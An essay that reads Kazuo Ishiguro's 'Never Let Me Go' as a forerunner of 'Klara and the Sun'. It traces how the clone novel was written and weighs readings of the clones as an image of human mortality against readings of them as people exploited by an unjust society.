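# Kazuo Ishiguro's "Never Let Me Go" as a forerunner of "Klara and the Sun"

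## The two novels and how "Never Let Me Go" was written

"Never Let Me Go" (2005) and "Klara and the Sun" (2021) are novels by Kazuo Ishiguro, a British writer born in Nagasaki in 1954 who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2017. Each narrator is someone whom other people made for a purpose. Kathy H., who narrates "Never Let Me Go", is a clone, copied from another person so that surgeons can one day take her organs. Klara is a robot sold as a companion for a child. Reviewers compared the two books as soon as the second appeared. Whether the clones were a first sketch for the robot depends partly on how Ishiguro came to write about clones.

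### The plots

Kathy is thirty-one and has worked for more than eleven years as a carer, a clone who looks after other clones between operations. The clones call the operations donations, and they say that a donor who dies, usually after the fourth, has "completed". Kathy first looks back on Hailsham, the country boarding school where she grew up with her friends Ruth and Tommy. The teachers, known as guardians, call the children students, fuss over their health and press them to make art. A visitor known as Madame takes the best pieces to what the children call the Gallery, and nobody explains why. One guardian, Miss Lucy, finally tells the children outright what their lives are for, and she leaves the school soon afterwards.

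At sixteen the friends move to the Cottages, a sort of halfway house where they live with other young clones. Ruth and Tommy are a couple by then. They hear a rumour that two clones who can prove they are in love may get a deferral, which would postpone their donations by a few years. Tommy guesses that Madame uses the art to judge whether couples are in love. Kathy leaves to become a carer and sees neither of them for ten years. When she becomes Ruth's carer, Ruth admits keeping Kathy and Tommy apart and gives them Madame's address. After Ruth completes, Kathy and Tommy, now a couple, take his drawings to Madame's house and find Miss Emily, Hailsham's former head, living there too. She tells them that deferrals never existed and that Hailsham collected the art to persuade outsiders that clones have souls. Tommy completes, and Kathy is left alone, with her work as a carer about to end and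 her own donations to come.

"Klara and the Sun" takes place in the United States at an unspecified future date. Klara is an Artificial Friend, or AF, a humanoid robot that runs on sunlight. Watching from the shop window while she waits for a buyer, she comes to believe that the Sun, whom she calls "he", can heal the dying. She goes home with Josie, a fourteen-year-old girl. Josie's mother has had her "lifted", or genetically edited for higher intelligence, and Josie is now gravely ill. Her older sister, Sal, has already died. The mother has also commissioned a robot body in Josie's likeness, which Josie thinks is a portrait. If Josie dies, Klara is to move into it and "continue" her.

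Klara instead hopes that the Sun will cure Josie. She pleads with him in a farmer's barn, and gives up some of the fluid in her head to wreck a machine whose smoke blocks his light. Some days after a second plea, sunlight pours into the sickroom and Josie begins to recover. Ishiguro never settles whether the pleading helped. Josie grows up and leaves for college, and Klara ends up in a yard for scrapped AFs, unable to walk, putting her memories in order. When the manager of her old shop comes by, Klara tells her how well things went.

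Both narrators look back from the end of their usefulness, and neither complains much. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ishiguro, Kazuo* calls Klara's fate very close to Kathy's, on the assumption that someone will dismantle Klara. Ishiguro doesn't show this happening, and on the last page Klara is still intact and says she likes her spot.

### From nuclear lorries to clones

Ishiguro tried to write about the students long before he made them clones. In his introduction to the novel's twentieth-anniversary edition in 2025, which Literary Hub reprinted, he describes a box file marked "Students Novel" that held notes, diagrams and some typed pages from two failed attempts, in 1990 and 1995. Each time he gave up and wrote a different book. The critic David Sexton identifies those books as "The Unconsoled" and "When We Were Orphans" in *Simple, Sparse and Profound*, his 2023 introduction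 to the novel.

Ishiguro had a group of people and a mood in the file. In Penguin Random House's *A Conversation with Kazuo Ishiguro*, an interview from around the time of publication, he recalls young people living in wrecked farmhouses, who argued over books, wrote the occasional essay and fell in and out of love, with no campus or teacher nearby. This setting plainly became the Cottages. He also knew that some fate would cut their lives very short and make them feel special, even superior, but he did not know what it was.

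For a decade Ishiguro tried out explanations for the students' short lives, including a virus and exposure to nuclear materials. The nuclear plan got quite far. As Sexton relates from an earlier interview, the students were to come across nuclear weapons that lorries were moving around the country at night, and so would live about thirty years instead of eighty. In one scene, a young hitchhiker on a foggy motorway gets a lift from a convoy carrying missiles. Ishiguro found all of it too tragic, too melodramatic or "simply ludicrous".

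These discarded versions matter for any claim about what the book anticipates. In them, the students' lives are cut short by bad luck, whether a virus or stumbling on a warhead. In the final version the students are clones. People have created them to use them up, and there must also be people who run the system and people who live longer because of it. This deliberate use makes Kathy seem related to Klara, and Ishiguro added it last, years after he had settled on the characters and their short lifespans.

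Ishiguro has given two accounts of how the answer came to him. He told Penguin Random House that about four years earlier, around 2001, he had heard a radio discussion of advances in biotechnology. He usually tuned out of such programmes, but this time he listened, and it gave him the framework for the students. Elsewhere, in remarks that Sexton quotes, he said of the same period that cloning, stem-cell research and Dolly the sheep were "very much in the air", and that he saw in them a metaphor for ageing and facing one's own death.

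In the 2025 introduction, Ishiguro gives most of the credit to younger writers, and says that two of them, Alex Garland and David Mitchell, liberated him. He doesn't mention the radio, and says only that Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult animal's cell, "might" have played a part; she had been on the front pages in 1997, two years after the second attempt. His tastes had formed on literature courses in the 1970s and among London novelists in the 1980s, when science fiction carried a stigma, and like many of his contemporaries he had assumed it had nothing to offer him. In the late 1990s he started having long lunches with Garland, the author of "The Beach", who talked about J.G. Ballard, Ursula K. Le Guin and John Wyndham without embarrassment, drew up a list of graphic novels for him to read and showed him an early draft of the zombie film "28 Days Later". On an American book tour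 in the autumn of 2000, he kept running into Mitchell, who was promoting his first novel, "Ghostwritten", and who would bring up H.P. Lovecraft and the "Matrix" film in the same conversation as Dickens and Dostoyevsky.

The accounts are broadly compatible. The radio programme explains where Ishiguro found the device, and the influence of Garland and Mitchell explains why he was ready to use it. In 1995, he might have heard the same broadcast and thought it better suited to another writer's kind of book.

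The third attempt began in the spring of 2001. As Ishiguro tells it on Literary Hub, the whole story came to him at once in the shower, and he felt relief and something close to queasiness. He wrote the same event in three narrators' voices and showed the samples to his wife, Lorna, who picked the one he already preferred. He wrote a rough first draft in nine months, then spent two more years revising it and threw away about eighty pages from near the end. He found the title on the sleeve of a jazz album by the pianist Bill Evans. It appealed to him because nobody can grant a request never to be let go, though it is reasonable to ask to be held for a long time.

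### An England that might have been

A line before the first chapter sets the story in "England, late 1990s". That was already the recent past when the book came out, and most of what Kathy remembers happened much earlier. Ishiguro told Penguin Random House that he had always pictured the England of the 1970s and 80s, with flat bare fields, drab streets and half-forgotten seaside towns. He thought of the book as "alternative history", like stories in which Hitler won the war. In his novel, one or two things in science went differently.

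Ishiguro described those things most exactly in Publishers Weekly (2005). He said he had imagined a world in which medical technology took the place of nuclear technology, and that history could as easily have gone that way. The finished novel leaves out the bomb of the abandoned drafts but keeps the idea of a science that advances beyond the control of the people in charge of it, and biology takes the role that physics had in the real twentieth century.

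Ishiguro avoided setting the novel in the future partly as a matter of taste. Futuristic landscapes did not excite him, and he said he lacked the energy to work out what cars, shops or cup-holders would look like. He also told Penguin Random House that he did not want to write anything a reader could mistake for a "prophecy". He wanted readers to find an echo of their own lives in the story, and a forecast would have let them treat the clones' fate as something that may happen to other people later.

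He carried this through by including little technical detail. Sexton points out that the technology in the book hardly goes beyond Rovers, Volvos, cassette tapes and Walkmans. Ishiguro does not explain how the clones were made, or how they survive for a while after losing organs. According to Sexton, the word "clone" first appears in chapter 14, long after most readers will have thought of it themselves.

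Sixteen years after "Never Let Me Go", Ishiguro did much of what he had declined to do in that novel. "Klara and the Sun" is set in a future with a new kind of machine and a new kind of child, and although he keeps the details vague, readers can hardly avoid asking whether things will turn out that way. The novel keeps biotechnology, in the lifting that makes Josie ill, and adds an artificial mind.

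Artificial intelligence is also missing from Ishiguro's accounts of the first novel's origin. He does not mention it to Publishers Weekly or to his publisher in 2005, or in the 2025 introduction, although by then he had published a novel narrated by a robot and could easily have connected the two. In the introduction he raises the possibility that the book is a metaphor for man-made systems and runaway technology, alongside the possibility that it is about the human condition, but he names no particular technology. He comes closest in an aside to Publishers Weekly, where he says he likes James Cameron's type of science fiction, and the magazine adds "Blade Runner" in brackets as the example. "Blade Runner", which Ridley Scott directed, is about manufactured people with very short lives, but Ishiguro only brought up the genre to explain that he had no interest in reimagining the whole world.

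Calling "Never Let Me Go" a forerunner, then, is a judgement readers make in hindsight. The judgement may still be sound, since a novel can prepare the ground for a later one without its author planning it. But Ishiguro's intentions in 2001 don't support it, so the case has to rest on what the two texts have in common.

This account depends on Ishiguro's memory of his own work, some of it more than twenty years old, and his two descriptions of the breakthrough differ in emphasis. His archive offers firmer evidence. The Harry Ransom Center, a research library at the University of Texas at Austin, bought it in 2015, six years before "Klara and the Sun" was published. According to UT Austin's *Ransom Center to Acquire Archive of Kazuo Ishiguro*, it includes notes and multiple drafts for each of the seven novels he had then published. The Japan Times (2015) listed "Never Let Me Go" among them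 and gave the price as just over $1 million. Ishiguro spent months organizing the papers and adding comments, and the archive is now open to researchers, as UT Austin's *Students, Researchers and Public Have Access to Archive of Nobel Laureate* reports.

### Readers and adaptations

"Never Let Me Go" is Ishiguro's most-read book. He writes on Literary Hub that it overtook "The Remains of the Day" in sales quite quickly, although the older novel had a sixteen-year head start, a Booker Prize and a celebrated film. In 2023, Sexton put sales at well over two million copies. The book has been translated into more than fifty languages, and English schools teach it for the GCSE, the exam pupils take at about sixteen. It was shortlisted for the Booker in 2005 but lost to John Banville's "The Sea" when the judges split evenly and the chair cast the deciding vote. Sexton, one of the judges who backed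 Ishiguro, still thinks the decision was wrong. In 2024, the novel came ninth in the New York Times list of the best books of the century so far.

Mark Romanek filmed "Never Let Me Go" in 2010 from a screenplay by Garland, with Carey Mulligan as Kathy, Keira Knightley as Ruth and Andrew Garfield as Tommy. Yukio Ninagawa directed a stage version in Japan, where a ten-part television series followed in 2016, and Suzanne Heathcote's English stage adaptation opened in 2024. An American series was cast in 2022, but the network FX later dropped it.

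"Klara and the Sun" made the Booker longlist in 2021. Its film adaptation, directed by Taika Waititi and starring Jenna Ortega as Klara, opened on 23 October 2026. Sony Pictures' *Klara and the Sun* (2026) lists it as a comedy and a drama and credits Ishiguro as an executive producer. Within four days, Scott (2026) called it a major flop in *Taika Waititi's Sci-Fi Movie Starring Jenna Ortega Flopped At The Box Office*, and Franco (2026) reported in *¡Adiós al Oscar! La nueva película de Taika Waititi y Jenna Ortega* that Spanish cinemas would not show it. Zhang (2026), in *‘Klara and the Sun’ Review*, enjoyed the performances but gave the film two stars, feeling that the bright colours and jokes obscured the novel's harder questions, such as what defines a human being once people can build lifelike ones.

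## The first reading: the clones stand for everyone

For twenty years readers have asked Ishiguro why the clones in "Never Let Me Go" don't run away. Kathy has her own car and spends her working life driving alone around England, but she never considers escaping. When Publishers Weekly asked him about this in January 2005, remarking that nobody holds a gun to the donors' heads, he answered that all of us face the end of our lives, and that our organs fail even if no surgeon removes them. People look to art, religion or love for something that will last after death, he said, but they all have the same fate to accept. He had compressed this experience into the thirty-odd years that the novel's three friends live.

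On this view, the clones don't rebel because, like readers facing old age, they have nowhere to run. Ishiguro told the magazine that many clone stories end up being about slavery and a fight for freedom, whereas he wanted to see how Kathy and Tommy, at least, would try to love each other and be friends in the time they had. Michael Bay's film "The Island", released a few months after the novel, has the obvious plot that Ishiguro passed up. A clone bred for spare parts learns the truth, escapes and fights to free the others. The American Interest (2011) calls the film a parable of the emancipation of the slaves, and contrasts it with the calm of Ishiguro's clones when they learn what they are.

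### A whole life by thirty

Ishiguro explained the device again the following month, in John Freeman's *Kazuo Ishiguro on Song Lyrics, Scones, and the Life He Could Have Had*. He said he had "concertinaed" a normal life of 60 to 85 years, but the clones "basically face the same questions we all face". His examples were what to hold on to when you know your fate, what you want to set right, what you regret, and what education and culture are for if you are going to die anyway.

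Each of these appears in the plot. Ruth sets one thing right before she dies by handing over Madame's address. Kathy holds on to her memories, which make up the novel. She also asks the question about education, almost in Ishiguro's words, when she and Tommy are in Madame's house. She wants to know why anyone bothered with the lessons, the books and the discussions if the students were only going to donate and die. Her complaint is about Hailsham, but people who went to ordinary schools could make it too.

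The clones go through all the stages of an ordinary life in a much shorter time. Hailsham is childhood, and the Cottages are the idle years after school. Then comes a job, and then illness, in the form of a series of operations that each leave the patient weaker. At thirty-one, Kathy has nursed her friends through their last illnesses and outlived nearly everyone she grew up with. Her school has closed, and she drives about half looking for the building. Ishiguro makes her sound like a woman of eighty by giving her ordinary experiences decades early.

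The way the children learn about the donations also fits this reading. Miss Lucy complains that the guardians have "told and not told" them, and by the time she spells it out they feel they have always more or less known. Most people would struggle to say when they learned that they were going to die. Sexton stresses this in his introduction, arguing that readers piece the truth together as slowly as the children do, "as we do in life". He quotes Ishiguro as saying that this was deliberate, and that readers would start out looking at a very strange group of people and gradually feel that "this is everybody's story".

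Sexton has held to this reading since he reviewed the novel in 2005. He began that review with a fragment from the "Pensées" in which Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, asks the reader to imagine men in chains, condemned to death. Each day some of them die in front of the rest, who see their own condition in it and wait their turn. Pascal calls this an image of the human condition, and Sexton said the same of the novel. He points out that for Pascal it was only part of the truth, since it describes people without God, but readers who don't believe in God have no such relief.

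Twenty years later, in *Kazuo Ishiguro’s everyday dystopia*, Sexton (2025) still found the book deeply unsettling, partly for new reasons. He noticed how far childhood needs protecting, "even at the cost of lies", and how little art can do for anyone in the end compared with common kindness. The second point goes beyond Pascal, whose prisoners can only look at one another in grief. Kathy can't save Ruth or Tommy, but she sits with them, brings them things and talks over old times. If the clones stand for everyone, Ishiguro seems to think such kindness is worthwhile while we wait to die.

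### The deferral

The rumour about deferrals is the best test of this reading, because it leads to Kathy and Tommy's only attempt to change their fate. They hear it on a day trip to Norfolk from Chrissie and Rodney, an older couple at the Cottages. Chrissie and Rodney, who did not go to Hailsham, have heard that its students get special treatment, and that a boy and a girl from there once had their donations put back by three or four years because they were properly in love and could show it. They hope to learn how to apply. Ruth pretends to know something about deferrals, but Tommy and Kathy have never heard of them.

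Tommy then works out how it could be true. Anybody could claim to be in love, so whoever decides must have a way of checking. Miss Emily once let slip that art shows what a person is like inside. Tommy reasons that Madame keeps her Gallery so that, when a couple applies, she can look up what each of them made long ago and judge whether they are well matched. The theory is wrong, but it isn't stupid given what he knows. It also worries him, because Madame never took any of his work, so he starts filling notebooks with tiny imaginary animals to show her.

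Ishiguro had told Publishers Weekly that people turn to art, religion or love against death, and Tommy's theory uses all three. Love is the grounds for the appeal, art is the evidence, and the religious element is the judge, a remote woman who collects the art without explaining herself and whom the children have been a little afraid of since they were small. In a 2021 interview with Mary Laura Philpott for the television programme *A Word on Words*, Ishiguro said the lovers think that surely their love "counts for something" and that fate might give them special treatment because of it.

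Miss Emily tells Kathy and Tommy that couples in love cannot defer their donations. She used to try to stamp out the rumour that they could, but gave up because it kept starting again from scratch somewhere else. She decided that most couples would never put it to the test, and that it gave them something to dream about. The way the rumour recurs strengthens the mortality reading considerably. Since clones in different places invent it independently, it looks more like something anyone in their position would come to believe than the result of a misheard remark at Hailsham.

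Miss Emily doesn't question whether Kathy and Tommy are in love. Their love is real, but it has no bearing on how long they will live. On the drive home, Tommy gets out of the car and screams in a dark field until Kathy holds on to him. Later he tells her that he imagines two people in a fast river, clinging to each other until the current pulls them apart. He says it is a shame, because he and Kathy have loved each other all their lives.

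Kathy and Tommy most regret starting so late. They lost those years because Ruth kept them apart and Kathy left the Cottages without a fight, not because of the donations. Ishiguro told Publishers Weekly that he tends to begin a novel with a question, and one of his examples was how we slowly ruin our lives. The friends ruin theirs in the same way as people who live to eighty. He also said that much human hope arises in the face of futility, and that he tries to leave his characters with some hope, however unlikely. Kathy is left with very little. After Tommy's death she stops by a field in Norfolk and half imagines him appearing on the horizon, then drives off to wherever she is supposed to be.

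### Klara's bargain with the Sun

In "Klara and the Sun", a similar appeal seems to work. From the shop window, Klara sees a beggar and his dog lying so still that she takes them for dead. The next morning they are alive in the sunshine, and she concludes that the Sun has given them a special kind of nourishment. In her first plea to him, made in the barn where she thinks he rests at night, she therefore offers to destroy the machine that pollutes his sky if he will give Josie the same nourishment. She keeps her promise, and then sees another machine just like the first.

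Klara has nothing left to trade for her second plea, so she argues from love. Josie and Rick, the boy next door, have planned their future together since they were small. After asking Rick whether his love is genuine, Klara vouches for it to the Sun and begs the Sun not to let death part the couple. Her argument is the same as Tommy's, that the power that decides how long people live should make an exception for a young couple who truly love each other. Josie recovers soon afterwards.

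Ishiguro told Philpott that one of his big questions from the beginning was whether to let Klara keep this faith or "shatter it for her". He thought of it as a religious instinct without the history of organised religion, a need to believe that something good and powerful is looking after her and the people she loves. In the earlier novel, Miss Emily shatters the clones' hopes. She can do this because they have placed those hopes in a person they can visit, whereas Klara has no one to visit who could tell her that the Sun's special nourishment never existed.

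This helps to explain what Ishiguro meant when he compared the two books in 2021. In The Irish Times' *Kazuo Ishiguro*, he said he had wanted "Klara and the Sun" to be "a kind of sunnier book" and "a kind of reply to Never Let Me Go". TAG24's *Nobel Prize winner Kazuo Ishiguro talks about his first novel* quotes a slightly narrower version, "almost like a reply, emotionally". The reply is in the feeling that the book leaves behind. He told The Irish Times that he often doesn't know what will happen in a plot but does know where he wants to end up emotionally. Klara began as something like a doll or soft toy in a story for five- or six-year-olds, so the novel didn't start out as an answer to the earlier one. The words and pictures in such stories present the world as a kind place while hinting at the sadness to come. Ishiguro hadn't grown more cheerful about society either. The Irish Times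 sets Klara's tone against the threats around her, and recalls his warning in his 2017 Nobel lecture that artificial intelligence and robotics might create "savage meritocracies".

Even so, in the more hopeful book, Josie appears to survive into adulthood because of a teenage romance that fades. She and Rick grow up and drift apart, and Klara worries that she misled the Sun. Rick tells her that what she said was true at the time. If the Sun did grant Klara's request, he did so on poor evidence. Kathy and Tommy get nothing for their love, although it lasts until Tommy dies.

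Klara never asks for anything for herself, and she ends up in the yard. A reader who takes her, like the clones, to stand for human life will see an old parent whose child has grown up and left. Ishiguro gives this reading some support. He told Philpott that Klara starts out like a baby but soon behaves like a parent, always asking what is best for Josie, and that she reminded him of his own mother. His mother died in 2019, and according to The Irish Times he made notes for the last parts of the novel at her bedside in the small hours. Klara's final pages are sad, but they are brighter than Kathy's because Klara believes that she did what she was made to do and that it worked.

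### Deaths that somebody arranged

Nobody decides that people should grow old, but the clones die because a government permits it, surgeons carry it out, and patients want their organs. The mortality reading leaves these people out. So does Tommy's image of the river, in which nobody controls the current. Pascal's image of men in chains implies a jailer, but Pascal has no interest in him, whereas Ishiguro lets Miss Emily, Hailsham's former head, talk for most of a chapter.

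If the clones stand for everyone, it is also odd that everyone else is in the book. The clones' donations have given the ordinary people of Ishiguro's England cures for cancer and other diseases that used to kill them. Kathy and Tommy's deferral would give them three or four years of what the recipients of their organs already receive, and somebody could have granted it. Their request differs from a dying person's wish for more time, which, as Ishiguro says of the request in his title, is "beyond anyone's gift".

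One can fairly answer that no metaphor matches its subject at every point, and that Ishiguro needed some device to shorten the characters' lives. But cloning, unlike the virus in his abandoned drafts, gave him a story in which many people are to blame for cutting those lives short. Taft (2025), in *Kazuo Ishiguro said he won the Nobel Prize for making people cry*, thinks those people should make readers angry.

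By 2025 Ishiguro had stopped insisting on one reading. Sexton reports that he had earlier welcomed readers to find a warning about biotechnology in the novel, but thought they had missed its inner heart if they stopped there. In the anniversary introduction on Literary Hub, Ishiguro declines to say why the clones don't run away or whether the book is bleak or uplifting, two questions he often hears. He traces both to the novel's two metaphors, one for evil man-made systems and the other for the human condition. He writes that the novel often tries to be both at once, which may be "both a strength and a weakness" because it sets parts of the story in conflict.

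One scene shows the conflict. As a child, Kathy dances alone to a song called "Never Let Me Go", holding a pillow, and sees Madame crying in the doorway. Kathy has been imagining a woman who was told she could never have a baby, has one after all, and is afraid of losing it. Years later Madame explains that she saw a new world coming, more scientific and efficient, with more cures, but harsh, and a little girl holding on to the old, kind world. Kathy's interpretation is about the human condition, while Madame's is about systems that people made. The scene is better because Ishiguro lets both stand. The overlap is less comfortable in the case of the deferral, because a reader who accepts the collapse of that hope as a truth about life also accepts, at least for the moment, that nobody could have done anything.

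The mortality reading therefore works best as an account of what it is like to be Kathy and why her voice sounds so familiar. It explains much less about why she has to die in her thirties.

### What the made beings are for

If the clones are a way of looking at human lives, the robot Klara may be too, and Ishiguro has often talked about her in these terms. He told Philpott that non-human characters let a writer exaggerate and focus on particular aspects of human nature. In Service95's *Dua & Kazuo Ishiguro Discuss His 2021 Novel ‘Klara And The Sun’* (October 2026), a conversation for the singer Dua Lipa's book club, he said he likes a narrator to be "a bit detached", so that the reader is "looking afresh at the world from a slightly odd angle". Klara suited him because she is intelligent, eager to learn and free of human baggage. He was less concerned with machines taking over than with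 the choices people make to secure their children's future and what might be lost as a result.

Critics have read both novels this way. *Clones and Other Sorrows* (Clayton, 2023) places "Never Let Me Go" among recent novels that use cloning to make readers think about what makes us human. The Bulwark calls the later novel's artificial intelligence "merely a foil" for what people risk by tampering with their own intelligence. *Someone made just for you* (Popescu, 2026) reports that Ishiguro wanted to see how a troubled family might change if it included someone who loves unconditionally.

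"Merely" is too strong, because Ishiguro knew and cared about real artificial intelligence. He told Philpott that he had been reading about it for years before the novel, and that he had a series of lunches and coffees with one of the field's leading pioneers. But the device does not depend on any view of what real machines are like. Kathy can stand for everyone almost literally, since she has a human body and dies when its organs are gone. Klara resembles a person because Ishiguro wrote her that way, and he told TAG24 that he hoped readers would find her touching "even though they know that she is not human". Readers could be touched just as easily if no real robot felt anything.

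## The second reading: the clones are made to be used

Mark Romanek's 2010 film of "Never Let Me Go" ends with Kathy wondering whether the clones' lives were so different from those of the people they save, since everybody completes in the end. The novel has no such line. e-flux's *What If I Want You to Let Me Go*, an essay on the film, rejects the idea as fake wisdom. The idea also excuses the people who decided to create Kathy and those who will receive her organs.

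The political philosopher Nancy Fraser makes the fullest case against those people. In *On Justice*, Fraser (2012) says she was sobbing uncontrollably by the last page, and argues that the novel is about an unjust society. Its members create the clones as walking stores of spare parts and give their interests little or no weight. Yet the clones live under the same basic rules as everyone else, and everyone else depends on them to stay alive. Fraser holds that justice requires equal concern for anyone who lives under a society's basic rules. She reads Kathy as speaking for sweatshop workers, cleaners and others whom the real economy uses up.

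Fraser assumes that the clones are copies of the people who receive their organs, but the novel never says so. After a failed trip to find the woman she might be a copy of, Ruth shouts that clones are copied from "trash", meaning addicts, prostitutes, tramps and convicts. She may be wrong, but if she is right, Fraser's case is stronger, because the society is taking organs from copies of people it had already rejected.

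### How the clones come to accept it

Nobody in the novel chases a clone. By the time Kathy is old enough to drive, she never thinks of driving away. Her upbringing at Hailsham, the kindest place in the system, is most of what made her this way.

The second reading starts from when the children are told things. Looking back, Tommy suspects that the guardians timed every fact so that the children were always slightly too young to understand it. They took each fact in anyway, and later knew it without having examined it. Kathy remembers that talks about sex tended to run into talk about donations. *The Humanity of Inaction* (Hoffman, 2013), a student paper comparing the novel with "The Island", shows how natural this seemed, since a warning about disease led easily to why disease mattered more for these children than for other people. At about thirteen, they were too interested in sex to dwell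 on donations.

Miss Lucy tries to undo this in a scene that the Nobel Prize website reprints as Ishiguro's *Excerpt from Never Let Me Go*. Sheltering from the rain before a game of rounders, she overhears a boy saying that he would have to go to America to become an actor. She tells the students that none of them will go to America, or even work in a supermarket, because they exist to donate their organs. They are fifteen by then, too old for the news to shock them, and they are mostly relieved when she stops.

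On the mortality reading, children everywhere learn about death in this gradual way. At Hailsham, though, adults chose the method and had a reason to. In a speech quoted in SnapRevise's *Never Let Me Go*, Miss Emily admits to Kathy and Tommy that the guardians kept things back and sometimes lied ("in many ways we fooled you"), but she says this sheltered them and gave them their childhoods. She has a point, since Kathy treasures those years, but the sheltering also produced calm donors.

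The lessons didn't help the children question any of this. In *Different Voices*, a collection edited by Partenza, Karadağ and Ettorre (2022), Marilena Saracino argues that Hailsham taught its students to absorb what they heard and never to test it. When Miss Lucy left, none of them thought to speak up for her. They had map lessons with Miss Emily, yet they arrived at the Cottages with no real idea of how far away places were or how hard they would be to reach.

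The novel's vocabulary also softens what is done to the clones. Hoffman points out that "donor" suggests a generous person who has agreed to give, which comforts the recipients as well as the clones, and that "complete" makes death on the operating table sound like an achievement. The staff in "The Island" call their clones "products", mostly out of their hearing, whereas the clones in Ishiguro's novel use Hailsham's gentler words among themselves. Fraser thinks such language does further harm, because people who have no word for an injustice can only see it as bad luck or their own fault. Her example is Tommy, whose childhood rages everyone treats as a flaw in his character. Near the end of the book, Kathy suggests that he was angry because at some level he always knew. Tommy says he was just being an idiot, then concedes she might be right.

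The students also have small privileges to protect. They earn tokens for their artwork and spend them at the Sales on second-hand goods that a van brings in from outside. Kathy admits that the Sales were usually a disappointment, but everyone had once found a jacket or a watch there and hoped for another such find. When the students get too excited and misbehave, Miss Emily tells them at assembly that they are "unworthy of privilege". They end up believing that they are special and have let somebody down.

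This sense of being special lasts into adulthood. One of Kathy's donors, who grew up somewhere much worse, keeps asking her about Hailsham so that he can imagine he went there, and she realises how lucky she and her friends were. CBHD's *The Banality of Evil* likens her luck to that of a concentration camp prisoner who hears that another camp kills people more painfully. The comparison is brutal, but it explains how Kathy can think herself lucky, since she compares her life with those of other clones and hardly ever with the lives of the people who will get their organs.

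Kathy's work also gives her something to be proud of. On the first page she mentions that her donors recover well and that hardly any become "agitated", even before a fourth donation. She has a car and a bedsit, and can often choose whom she looks after. She can imagine other carers resenting her for these privileges, so there is resentment among the clones, but it is directed at each other rather than at the people who use them.

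Bennett, in *The Cambridge Companion to Kazuo Ishiguro*, sees this pattern across Ishiguro's novels, where devotion to a job makes the narrators collude in a harm they may think they are reducing. Kathy fits the pattern because the donors she calms are easier to operate on again. But if she had done the job badly, Ruth and Tommy would still have donated, with less comfort. She cannot comfort her friends without also helping the system.

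### Why readers should be angry

Taft noticed how many critics marked the novel's twentieth anniversary by reporting that it had made them cry, and he distrusts that response. By his account, Ishiguro first makes readers feel close to Kathy and then a little superior to her, because they assume they would have fought back, and this makes her easy to pity. The love story then leads readers to want Kathy and Tommy to live because they have grown fond of them. The public in the novel accepts the donations because it wants its own children, spouses, parents and friends to live. Taft thinks the two wishes follow the same logic, which makes readers complicit and the proper target of Ishiguro's anger.

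The argument is strongest against the deferral, which would have spared one couple and left every other donor in the queue. Fraser similarly compares it to the draft deferments that American students could get during the Vietnam War, which gave a lucky few a way out while the war went on. The argument is less convincing against readers in general, because most people who want Kathy and Tommy to live would be glad to see the whole programme stop. But they might hesitate if stopping it meant that their own child died of cancer, and that hesitation is enough for Taft's argument.

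Bruce Robbins reached a related conclusion in "Cruelty Is Bad" (2007). *Conditioned Insularity in Kazuo Ishiguro's Novels* (Marshall, 2025) summarises him as arguing that readers see this world through a character of limited awareness, and so have to ask whether their own happiness also depends on "a blinkering of awareness". Kathy gets through her days by attending closely to a lost cassette or a friend's tone of voice, and comfortable people outside the novel get through theirs in much the same way, except that other people suffer for it.

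Robert Eaglestone, a professor of literature, takes a harsher view in Royal Holloway's *Professor Robert Eaglestone on Never Let Me Go*, calling the donations a medical genocide hidden in plain sight, with victims and perpetrators both complicit. "Complicit" is a strong word for Kathy, who helps keep the programme running but had no say in it and has never known anything else.

Ishiguro again answered a question about rebellion in DW's *'Klara and the Sun,' Kazuo Ishiguro's new novel* (2021). In 2005 he had answered that nobody can run away from death. This time he said that people are not good at rebelling. By and large they accept orders, and even in the free and prosperous West he constantly sees people stay in violent families and bad situations. But people do leave violent families, and others can help them to, so these later examples belong with the second reading. He had said something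 close to this in an earlier interview. *Decline of Welfare State in Neoliberal Context in Never Let Me Go* (Kim, 2021) quotes him as saying that the clones are passive because they are part of their community and cannot stand outside it.

The clones' passivity may seem odder to some audiences than to others. Hoffman quotes Romanek as saying that nobody asked why the clones didn't run when he showed the film in Russia and Japan. Hoffman thinks it is mainly Americans who ask this.

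### A public that has its cures

In Madame's house, Miss Emily tells Kathy and Tommy a short history of the programme. The breakthroughs came quickly after the war, and the cures arrived before anyone had asked sensible questions about them. For a long time people preferred to believe that the organs came "from nowhere", as LitCharts' *Never Let Me Go* relates. By the time they began to worry about the clones, it was too late, because people who had come to see cancer as curable would not give up the cures. So they kept the clones out of sight and told themselves that clones were less than human.

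Nobody in this account is especially cruel. People love their families and would rather not know where the organs come from, and Miss Emily doesn't expect them to change. Her movement wanted clones to grow up in decent conditions and tried to show the public that they deserved to, but it never tried to abolish the donations.

Even the reformers are repelled by the clones. When Kathy is about eight, Ruth claims that Madame is afraid of the children, and a group of them test this as a dare by walking up close to her all at once. Madame freezes and seems to be holding back a shudder in case one of them touches her. The children come away shaken, and Kathy realises that Madame fears them as other people fear spiders. An essay on spiders in Post45 (2015) uses the scene to make the point that such fear is mutual. Years later, Miss Emily tells Kathy that she too had to fight down her revulsion almost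 every day.

This complicates Fraser's view that segregation protects the system by preventing people from discovering how much they have in common with clones. Miss Emily lived among the children for years and was sure they were fully human, yet she still recoiled from them. Meeting the clones may be necessary for treating them justly, but it isn't enough.

A scandal ended the movement. James Morningdale, a scientist working illegally in a remote part of Scotland, wanted to offer parents children with enhanced abilities, such as superior intelligence or athletic talent. The authorities stopped him, but the public was already frightened. Miss Emily explains that people accepted clones made to supply organs, but feared that a generation of created children "demonstrably superior" to everyone else might take over. People no longer wanted any reminder of what science could make. Hailsham's wealthy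 supporters withdrew and the school closed.

Hailsham had nothing to do with the Morningdale scandal, and its students had never threatened anyone. But the school's whole argument was that created children could be as sensitive and intelligent as other children, and after the scandal people no longer found this reassuring. Saracino thinks the experiment was bound to fail anyway, because the school kept treating its students as material to shape.

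### The lifted children

In "Klara and the Sun", parents pay to have their children "lifted", a procedure very like what Morningdale offered. Most children in Josie's world are lifted, although the procedure can be fatal and killed her sister. Rick, who is brilliant with drones, is not lifted, so hardly any college will consider him. His mother asks a former lover to bend the rules for him, but ruins the chance by quarrelling. Paul Kincaid, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, sees a new class division here but complains that Ishiguro keeps it too far in the background for anyone to tell how it would work.

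The public in "Never Let Me Go" recoils from the idea of superior children, while parents in "Klara and the Sun" choose to have them. The simplest explanation is that the superior children are now their own. Morningdale's customers would have had children who competed with everyone else's. In the later novel, most families have joined in, and parents are afraid to be the ones who held back. They are still putting their own families first, as Miss Emily said the public did, but this now endangers the children it is supposed to help.

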